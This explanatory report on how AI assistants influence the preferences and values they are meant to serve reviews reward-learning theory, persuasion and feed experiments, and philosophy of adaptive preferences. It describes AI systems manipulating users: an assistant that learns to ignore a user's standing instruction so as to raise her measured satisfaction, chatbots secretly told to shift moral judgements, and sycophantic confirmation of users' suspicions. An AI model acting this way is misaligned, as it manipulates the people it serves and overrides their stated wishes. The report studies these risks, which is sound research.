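# Preference change and the problem of aligning AI with values it can influence

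## What preference change is and why AI assistants cause it

A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, and it may show in what they choose, report or feel. Preferences can change, as when people lose the taste for a food, come to want children or stop caring about a career. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly treated preferences as fixed. This causes a problem when the system that serves someone's preferences also influences them. A user may then be satisfied because their wants have shifted towards what the system can easily supply.

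*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier instruction or her new one?

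Whether Alice's preference has changed depends on why she now wants the burger. Perhaps her doctor told her that the first test results were wrong. Then she has a new belief. She still weighs health against taste as before, but thinks a burger will do her no harm. Perhaps she skipped lunch, had a bad day and will regret the burger by ten o'clock. Then the craving is a passing mood. But if she now ranks the burger above the salad even though her beliefs are the same and she is no hungrier than usual, her preference has changed in the ordinary sense. A change in her values would go deeper, since values are lasting standards by which a person judges what matters and are more general than any ranking of dinners. If Alice no longer thinks good health is worth much trouble, the change should also show in how she sleeps and exercises.

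It is also possible that only the timing of the choice changed. People give extra weight to immediate rewards. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the quicker one as it gets close. Alice may have known this about herself, which would explain why she asked the assistant for refusals and not just advice. In that case, her first request expressed a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. She wanted to become someone who eats differently, and she didn't want a later craving to override that.

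The assistant sees only a message asking for a burger. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief or a bodily urge should generally not count as a change in what a person wants, and they call the case of someone who has just eaten debatable. But they concede that current methods of learning from people's behaviour can't distinguish between these. For example, such methods may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

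### How AI systems learn what people want

In machine learning, a reward function gives actions and outcomes a numerical score, and a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and adjusts its policy to make the total score over many steps as large as possible. In symbols, it maximises the expected sum of R(s, a, s′), where R is the reward function, s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows.

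In a game, R can be the points scored. Nobody can write down such a score for a good answer to a worried patient, so developers get it from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare alternative responses, developers fit a model that predicts which response people will prefer, and the assistant then learns a policy that earns high predicted scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on human moral judgements that shift over time, both methods are vulnerable because they assume that preferences stay stable.

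The formula makes this assumption because R doesn't depend on the date or the person's state of mind, so it gives a situation the same score whether Alice considers it in January or in June. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the problem to a 2023 survey that listed shifting preferences among the open problems of RLHF, and extends the concern to whole societies, whose values change across generations and sometimes abruptly.

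Asking people what they prefer, or helping them, can change their preferences. If preferences changed only on their own, the problem would just be outdated data, and developers could fix it by regularly asking people again.

### Why assistance brings influence with it

Influence, in the sense used here, is the difference an AI system makes to how a person's preferences develop, compared with its inaction. The argument that an assistant can't avoid it goes like this:

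1. People often form their preferences while choosing.
2. An assistant has to select what to offer, put it in some order, phrase it somehow and decide what to ask.
3. No way of doing these things is neutral.
4. So what the assistant does affects what people later prefer.

The evidence that people form preferences while choosing is old and, within limits, strong. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of it. In one experiment, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. The gamblers split about evenly when asked to choose between the bets. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would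 sell each one, about 88% put a higher price on the second bet, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the first. If the gamblers had simply been reporting settled preferences, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts the bet could pay. Economists disliked the result. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen ways it might be an artefact, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed an experiment to eliminate it, but the reversals persisted. Reversals also occur with choices other than bets. In another study Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of respondents reversed their preference in this way.

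The wording of a question can affect people's choices, as can the type of question. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 would die, only a minority chose it.

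The constructive view has limits. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Alice doesn't construct her dislike of olives each time somebody offers her one. Two groups of economists eventually eliminated the betting reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People get that sort of practice when choosing lunch but rarely when choosing a career or a cancer treatment, which they might well discuss with an assistant at length.

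An assistant has to select options, order them, phrase them and ask questions. Suppose Alice types "what should I have tonight?" Listing every restaurant that delivers to her would be useless, so the assistant names a few, and one of them comes first. It describes the soup as light or as warming. It may ask how hungry she is, or what her doctor recommended, and each question makes her think about something different just before she decides. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat any attempt to find out what people prefer as an intervention in how they come to prefer it. They also separate the actions that a system has learned to take from the structure of the interaction, meaning the menus, prompts and framings that its designers set. Designers therefore influence users even through the parts of a product that don't learn.

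The claim that no design is neutral is the easiest to overstate, because a design can be neutral in some reasonable senses. An assistant that shuffles its restaurant suggestions favours none of them over the long run, and its maker may have no stake in what anyone eats. But on a given evening, Alice still sees the suggestions in one particular order. Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and so affects what people learn to do and eventually want. The argument requires only the weaker claim that, for any design, some alternative would have left some users wanting something else.

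A preference that Alice forms at six o'clock might be gone by seven, so it affects her later preferences only if something links the two. One such link is action. Alice might order the soup, like it and order it again, or she might never try it and so never find out whether she likes it. People learn what they like partly from what they do, so an assistant that influences their actions also influences which experiences they can learn from.

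Memory, personalisation and prediction should all make the effect larger, though this is inferred from how they work, and experiments on users would be needed to measure the increase. An assistant with memory can return to the same theme for months, renewing an influence that would otherwise have faded, and it can use its record of Alice's past choices to decide what to offer next. Personalisation lets it pick the description that works on Alice in particular. It also means that she and her neighbour see different options, so neither can easily notice what the other was never shown. Prediction lets the assistant act before Alice has thought about a choice, when her preference is weakest, for example by putting dinner in her shopping basket before she has considered what to eat. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, choices change preferences most often when the preferences are weak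 or uncertain to begin with. Memory can also serve Alice's earlier preferences by letting the assistant remind her of what she asked for, though the reminder influences her too.

### Silence, small effects and plain facts

An assistant that helps people also influences them. It could avoid this by saying nothing, since by the definition above a system that never acts has no influence, but then it would no longer be assisting anyone. Carroll and colleagues base their own definition on a comparison with an "inaction policy", under which a person's preferences follow the course they would have taken without the system. Alice might have wavered about her diet anyway, for example, which would be a natural shift that the assistant didn't cause.

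Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is also harder to identify than it sounds. Alice gave her assistant a standing order to refuse fast food. If it ignores her new message, the old order stays in force and she gets no burger, which she can't tell apart from a refusal. And if she has relied on it for her shopping for a year and it doesn't respond tonight, her situation is quite different from what it would be if she had never owned it.

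A more serious objection is that the effects are trivial or cancel out. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a long commute or a private office, and then to choose between two imaginary offers that combined them. By the time the students chose, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they were choosing, but a week later the ratings had returned to their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift disappeared within 15 minutes. If all constructed preferences behave like this, there is little reason to worry about an assistant's influence on them.

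Other results point to longer-lasting effects, though the literature is messy. Psychologists had long reported that people like a thing more after choosing it, but critics showed that the standard experiment could produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed, because a choice also reveals a liking that the first rating missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for this flaw, with 2,191 participants, and still found a modest effect of 0.40 standard deviations. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen three years earlier, but only if they had made the choice themselves and not on a computer's instruction. If that holds up, leaving the final decision to the user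 does not protect against influence, because choosing from an assistant's shortlist can have the same lasting effect.

But Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered experiment with real money and found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. Participants chose between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly either clearly better or clearly worse, so chance determined whether they took the lottery or rejected it. They then chose between that lottery and a new one, and picked the original about equally often whether they had earlier taken it or rejected it.

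These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately studied choices that involved no trade-offs and offered nothing to learn, and they leave open how choices with trade-offs affect preferences. In the first job experiment, Simon and colleagues told the students before the last round of ratings that both companies had moved out of state, so nobody lived with the decision, even in imagination, whereas Alice eats what she orders. The findings probably mean that a single choice with no consequences often has little effect on preferences, and that lasting influence comes from repetition and from what people go on to experience. Small pushes from unrelated sources may well average out, but there is no particular reason to expect this of pushes from one assistant that follows the same policy every evening.

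The last objection, that giving information isn't shaping anyone, is partly right. If the assistant correctly tells Alice that the burger has less salt than the soup, and she orders the burger, she has learned a fact and applied the same concern for her health as before. Carroll and colleagues point to a distinction in the literature between fundamental preferences and the ones people derive from them using their beliefs, and most people are happy to have a derived preference corrected. But the assistant chose that fact out of hundreds, and the framing experiments show that two accurate descriptions of one outcome can lead to opposite choices. Doctors have the same problem. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that a physician who lays out the options for a patient helps construct the patient's preferences, can't avoid this by sticking to the facts, and should do it consciously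 and without dominating.

### Effects, incentives and manipulation

If the argument succeeds, it shows that an assistant will have *some* effect on what people want. It doesn't support the two stronger conclusions that people have drawn from it.

One reason AI assistants change people's preferences is that they have an incentive to. A system has an influence incentive when changing people's preferences helps it score higher on its objective. Carroll and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the incentive exists when every best-scoring policy changes how the preferences develop. An assistant that lists restaurants alphabetically will give some users a taste for places beginning with A, but it has no influence incentive because it gains nothing by doing so. In the continuation of Alice's story, by contrast, developers have trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction,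 and during training, soothing her worries about health produced more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy by that measure is to ignore her first request and support the unhealthy habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of how she got there, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

The other conclusion is that the influence is manipulative. Manipulation is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works on a person, and accounts differ on what makes it so. Some influence is welcome, and it is most of what people pay a tutor or therapist for. Carroll and colleagues compare two cases. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but a recommender shows him some, he becomes a believer, and now he wants more. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her.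 It nudges her to work out anyway, and once she has some energy she is in favour of nudges, including for the next time she is tired. The models of the two cases are identical, and in both the person scores the intervention at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. Many people would object to what happened to Bob and not to what happened to Diana, though some would find the trainer paternalistic. The scores can't resolve that disagreement because they are the same in both cases.

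## What experiments show about AI changing opinions, values and preferences

Researchers can measure an AI system's influence by randomly giving it to some people and not others, then comparing what the two groups later say or do. Changes in the group without the system provide an estimate of how much people would have changed anyway.

Most of these experiments measure opinions, meaning views on a particular issue, such as whether prosecutors treated a politician fairly. An opinion can change because someone has learned a fact, just as Alice might order a burger because her test result improved. So a change of opinion doesn't show that anyone's preferences or values have changed. Some experiments come closer to measuring preferences, because participants report how much they like a television programme, which political issues they would put first, or how they rank their values.

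### Displayed ratings and political feeds

A recommender system predicts how much each user will like an item, and some shops and streaming services display the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, tested whether seeing the prediction changes how much people say they like the item. They ran three laboratory experiments, two with television programmes and one with jokes. Viewers rated each programme straight after watching it, and the displayed ratings significantly affected their own. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

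The experiments don't show whether people's enjoyment changed or only the ratings they gave. A viewer who found a comedy fairly funny could give it three stars or four, and seeing a predicted rating of four might tip her towards four without making her enjoy it more. An immediate rating also doesn't show whether she would choose the programme again next week. The result still matters for a system that learns from ratings, because what it records as her taste partly reflects its own prediction.

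Social media feeds allow longer experiments. A feed algorithm selects and orders posts for each user, while a chronological feed shows the newest first. In an article for Bocconi University, Costa reports that researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the trial tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

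*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what users did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and they began to follow conservative activists. After the algorithm was turned off, they kept following those accounts, so the activists' posts still appeared in their feeds.

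This could also explain the Facebook result. A trial that only turns an algorithm off starts with people who have already used it, perhaps for years. According to Nature Asia's summary of the research, the earlier trials couldn't show whether that exposure had already shaped people's views. The same difficulty came up with Alice, who had relied on her assistant for a year. The X trial supports this explanation because switching the algorithm on clearly had an effect there, while switching it off had none, as on Facebook.

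Other differences may have contributed. X in 2023 ranked posts differently from Facebook in 2020, and there is no reason to expect a feed with no political slant to shift the average user's views in either direction. The trial randomized who changed feeds but not which feed people started with, and those on X's chronological feed had presumably chosen it. They may therefore have responded to the algorithm differently from people who were already using it.

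The trial found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. But the trial did change more than opinions. It changed how people ranked issues, which is a preference in the sense used here. It also changed which accounts they chose to follow, which affects what they see from then on.

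### Chatbots told to persuade

In many chatbot experiments, researchers tell the language model which way to influence people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews work in which people wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side of a debate. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned toward that side. Most didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

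Other experiments target beliefs. Costello and colleagues weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories through personalised conversations with GPT-4, and Rahman and colleagues list this among the effects that lasted well beyond the conversation. If the chatbot did this by giving people accurate facts, this is the least troubling type of influence, like telling Alice how salty the soup is.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgements instead. The final sample was 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. They rated the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating, and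 four with another that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more after 14 to 16 days.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The control ratings hardly changed. The researchers calculated that the shifts at two weeks were between one and about two standard deviations, which is very large for such a short conversation.

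One reason for caution is regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so a scenario that someone rated unusually high will tend to get a lower rating next time, and an unusually low rating will tend to rise. Because the first rating determined which way the chatbot argued, this drift would look like successful persuasion. It might not show up in the control scenarios. Their average rating was near the middle of the scale, so they probably included both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this explanation out, but choosing the chatbot's direction of argument at random would have been a cleaner way to avoid the problem.

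Some of their conclusions also go further than the data:

- They describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the ratings straight after the conversation and at follow-up didn't differ significantly.
- They infer that participants were unaware of the influence because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. People can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to change their minds.
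- They suggest that a chatbot's influence may outlast that of other people, but no human persuader took part, so the comparison relies on a different study.

It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed anyone's *values*. A value is a standard that applies across cases, and someone can judge one manager's favouritism less harshly without changing their standards. Someone who had come to care less about fairness at work would probably also want less punishment. Participants rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the overall effect on these ratings was modest after the conversation and had disappeared two weeks later. The ratings did rise at follow-up where the chatbot had argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of response and that their instructions to the chatbot didn't target it. A better test would give participants scenarios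 they had never discussed with the chatbot.

### Chatbots told to stay neutral

When people ask a chatbot about a hard decision, it usually hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to this ordinary use in a study of 200 American adults, and they preregistered their analysis plan.

The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote down what they would recommend, and completed a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner preferred to stay. In the second round only, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything, and these instructions didn't mention any values. The other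 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire describes people who care about various things and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating from their scores, so that the result showed which values a person put first and not how generously they used the scale. They then calculated

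personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

Here, OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (roughly, ambition and status), CO is conservation (security and tradition) and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each value's multiplier is the number of questions about it. A positive score means someone gives personal interests more weight than social ones. The effect of a conversation is the change in this score between the first and second rounds for people who used a chatbot, minus the change for people who read the summary.

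All three chatbots moved people towards personal focus, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from self-enhancement. Ambition became more important relative to everything else, though participants didn't report caring much less about others. In the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so the effect faded quickly, as did the changed ratings of job features in the experiments by Simon and colleagues.

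To explain why a neutral chatbot would make people more ambitious, Rahman and colleagues point to earlier tests in which commercial models' answers reflected the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which put more weight on personal achievement. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. People spent almost four minutes longer on the dilemma with the chatbot than with the summary, and perhaps typing out their thoughts about a job offer was enough to bring ambition to mind. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the back-and-forth with the chatbot from that of the extra time and reflection.

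Participants' written advice reused words and ideas from their own chatbot conversation more than from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But this borrowing didn't explain how far an individual's values shifted. The researchers also didn't score which option the advice favoured, so the experiment can't show whether anyone recommended something different as a result.

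Even with these gaps, this is the most direct evidence here that a chatbot can unintentionally affect people's values, even when it declines to recommend anything. People's ratings of the chatbot didn't predict how far their values shifted. An effect that fades in minutes can still have consequences if someone makes a decision during those minutes. For example, Alice might accept a job in another city while talking to her assistant, and her priorities might return to normal only after she has taken it.

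The effect in Hong Kong may have lasted longer because that chatbot argued for a position. Participants there also rated the same scenarios each time, so they could recall the chatbot's arguments or their own last answer, whereas Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questions. Deliberate attempts to change values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, that still had detectable effects on values after four weeks.

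Neither experiment resembles using the same assistant for a year. Teng and colleagues call for studies lasting months or years, and Rahman and colleagues call for studies of repeated use, to find out whether such shifts add up or wear off as people get used to the system. Participants in both experiments were also judging other people's situations. They might resist a chatbot more, or confide in it more, when the problem is their own.

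### Value judgements in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had of their own accord with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models rate the conversations instead of reading them. The results show how often people put themselves in a position where Claude could change them, but without a comparison group, they can't show how much it changed anyone.

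The researchers call this position "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three types. Reality distortion is about facts, and action distortion is about handing over personal decisions. Value judgement distortion, the type closest to this report's subject, arises when people hand over judgements about what is right, good or worth prioritising, so that the AI's values might replace their own.

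A small model filtered out conversations that clearly carried no such risk, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for each type. A conversation counts as mild if, for example, someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a person after three dates and the AI firmly says yes. It counts as moderate if the AI flatly tells a student who wants to study art to obey their parents and choose engineering, because so much depends on that single answer. In severe cases, people systematically defer to the AI, for example by asking more than 40 times whether they are a good person or by saying that they trust its judgement above their own. In a check on 50 conversations, the larger model's rating matched a human's about 74% of the time and was within one level about 96% of the time.

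Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value judgement distortion. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three types, compared with under 1% in software development.

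In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot was set up to influence people, whereas here users usually asked for Claude's verdict on whether they had been wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulative. Claude sometimes replied by calling the partner toxic or telling the user to leave, and users rarely pushed back. Although a friend might say the same things, and some of the partners may have deserved it, the researchers' concern is that Claude gave these verdicts without helping people work out what they themselves valued.

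The rules for value judgements exclude cases where the AI only agrees with a judgement the user has already expressed. They therefore miss a likely effect of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which is to harden people's existing views. Sycophancy is clearer in the results on facts, where it was the most common source of potential distortion. Typically, someone voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the person built on that. In most of these cases, the distortion became more serious as the conversation went on. This is suggestive, but without a comparison group it can't show how far the same people would have gone with a more sceptical assistant, or with none.

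In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, because the models changed over that period and the people who chose to leave ratings may have changed too. Developers who train on such ratings may reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers tested this using 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common such takeovers were.

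Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations in which a user's value judgement had actually been distorted. They counted a conversation only if it contained evidence that the user had adopted a moral position from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. They found no such case among the 1.5 million conversations. They warn against taking this as good news, since people may regret a change without telling the chatbot, or not notice it for years.

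Their rules also describe what counts as genuine moral learning. It includes cases where someone thinks over the AI's view, adopts it as their own and feels that it truly represents them, even if they have reversed their position. The rules also accept changing one's mind after the AI corrects a factual mistake, and putting into words a value one already held. Signs of learning include arguing back during the conversation, feeling clearer afterwards, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

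This is a reasonable description of learning, but it depends on what the person thinks afterwards, which the AI may also have influenced. Bob, who came to believe the conspiracy theories that a recommender showed him, would probably say that he had decided for himself. Researchers can check a false belief against the facts. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most of the people in their examples still held the belief at the end. Researchers have no comparable check for values. If Alice's assistant gradually talked her out of caring about her health and this never bothered her, Sharma and colleagues' method would not count it as a distortion.

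## Adaptive preferences and transformative experiences

People can stop wanting something because they can't have it, without anyone persuading them. In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference is a poor reason to keep them from him.

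Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the word more broadly, for preferences that shift towards whatever a person already has.) On Elster's account, the person's belief that an option is out of reach must explain the change, not the qualities of the options. The change must also happen "behind the back" of the person, as an unconscious escape from the frustration of wanting what she can't have. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, identifies further features of Elster's examples. People tend to disparage what they can't have instead of warming to what they can. They often end up with more scorn than the situation calls for, and they change back quickly if the thing becomes available, as the fox probably would if a gust of wind brought the grapes down.

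The economist's usual idea of rationality gives no grounds for criticising him. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster works with two theories of rationality. The thin theory requires only consistency, and a fox who thinks the grapes are sour and leaves them alone is consistent. The broad theory also requires beliefs and desires to be reasonable in themselves. Elster's standard for desires is autonomy, meaning roughly that they should be the person's own.

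### The fox and the character planner

Elster does not object to character planning, his term for deliberately adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances. For example, a singer who will never be good enough for opera might set out to love choral music instead. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that she is hard to tell apart from the fox in the sour grapes fable, since both have fitted their wants to what they believe is possible.

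Elster describes the difference between the fox and the singer in several ways, and Colburn finds fault with each. Elster sometimes calls the fox's change "purely causal", but presumably the singer's plan has causes too. He also stresses that planning is conscious, but most preferences form unconsciously, and nobody thinks that getting hungry undermines a person's autonomy. His most promising suggestion is that a drive shapes the fox's preference, whereas a meta-preference shapes the singer's. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but her upbringing has taught her to want only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance. A meta-preference shaped her preference, yet she hardly seems autonomous.

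Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under *covert* influence, meaning that the true explanation of his preference would no longer explain it if he knew about it. He can't sincerely find the grapes sour while believing that they seem sour only because he can't reach them, but the singer can openly say that she took up choral music because opera was closed to her. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the preferences people end up with and argues that only the planner's preferences are coherent. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general but has turned against these ones.

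### Accepting deprivation and adjusting to disability

Suppose Rosa's parents sent her brothers to school and kept her at home. At ten she desperately wanted to go. At forty she says that school isn't for women like her, and she has no interest in the new free evening class in her village. Daniel was a keen hill walker until an accident left him unable to walk. For a year he wanted little except his old life back. Now he sails, sees his friends more than he used to, and seldom thinks about the hills. Each of them stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it, but most people would worry about Rosa's preference and not Daniel's.

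Elster's account, which looks at how a preference arose, doesn't reliably separate Rosa's preference from Daniel's. Hers seems to have formed without her noticing, but Daniel probably never planned his either. If his wants adjusted to his abilities during physiotherapy without his noticing, his preference is as adaptive as hers. And if Rosa decided at fifteen that longing for school was making her miserable, and worked to give up that longing, Elster would have to count her as a character planner. Colburn's version handles Daniel's case better because Daniel knows why he took up sailing, but Rosa may also know why she gave up on school.

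Another approach is to look at what the person has given up. Breakey reports that Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen object to adaptive preferences because such preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good for them, and hold back change in developing countries. On this view, adapting isn't itself a fault. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum accepts that children who would like to fly are better off once they drop the wish. Education, unlike flying, is plausibly a basic human good, so there is reason to worry about Rosa.

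Serene Khader, in *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment*, agrees that adaptive preferences are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives. But she objects to treating the women who hold them as victims with damaged autonomy. Rosa may be choosing reasonably among bad options, for example if she would lose the support of her husband's family by joining the class. In that case, changing her options matters more than changing her preferences.

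Daniel is a hard case for this approach because being able to move around is plausibly a basic good too. If the good is walking, his contentment looks like a mistake, a conclusion many disabled people would find insulting. If it is getting where you want to go, he may already have it, given a wheelchair and ramps. So the verdict depends on the wording of the list of goods. Breakey suggests a way to make the list less arbitrary. People adapt to a great deal, but when nothing they do makes a difference, they tend to become helpless rather than content, so some control over one's life may be a need and not just a want.

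Another, simpler difference is that Daniel's preference fits a limit that is still there and doesn't keep him from anything he could have, while Rosa's has outlasted the limit and now keeps her out of a class she could join.

Donald Bruckner has written one of the few major defences of adaptive preferences. As Breakey reports his view, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she has ever reflected on it, and regardless of where it came from or what it is for. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, but she need not have acquired it that way. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. She now loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her, however bad the origin of her love for it.

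This doesn't excuse the fox, who has formed a belief about the grapes without evidence. He could have admitted that they were ripe and stopped wanting them. Breakey calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that you are unlikely to fulfil. Failing to fulfil them is painful, and so is the worry of depending on luck.

Daniel passes Bruckner's test easily, but Rosa may pass it too, because she would reflect using standards she learned in the household that kept her at home. Friedman's obedient wife would endorse her obedience for the same reason. The test could require better reflection, perhaps after Rosa has spent a month in the class and talked to women who learned to read late in life. That would make it more convincing, but the result would then depend on what she would think after an experience that might itself change her.

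Bruckner gives a good reason not to force Rosa to go to school, but not a reason for the village to close the class, since it can respect her refusal and still keep the offer open. Similarly, Breakey accepts adaptive preferences as people's own but is wary of letting them play certain roles in politics.

### Paul's argument about becoming a parent

Rosa can't fully know what it would be like to read until she can do it. L. A. Paul thinks people face a similar difficulty in one of the commonest big decisions of all. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple who decide whether to have their first child in the way that parenting guides recommend, by imagining what it would be like for them. Together with her later *Transformative Choice*, which stresses that parenthood also changes people's preferences, the argument goes like this:

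1. To choose rationally, people need at least a rough value for each possible outcome. The expected value of an act a is the sum of P(o | a) × V(o) over its outcomes o, where P is probability and V is value, and the rational choice is the act with the highest total.
2. For this couple, the value that matters is what it will be like for them to have a child.
3. Nobody can know what that is like before having one.
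4. So the couple have nothing to put in for V, even roughly.
5. Having a child may also change what they care about most, so the same outcome could have one value by their present standards and another by their later ones.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people have to undergo it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or what it is like to be them. She thinks having a first child is both for most people. If she is right, a couple can't rationally choose whether to have a child on the basis of what they imagine being parents would be like.

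Premise 2 is the easiest to reject, because people can choose on other grounds. Paul agrees that they can. People once had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm, and she allows that moral considerations may deserve a larger role today. She objects to the modern idea that couples should look inward and work out what would fulfil them.

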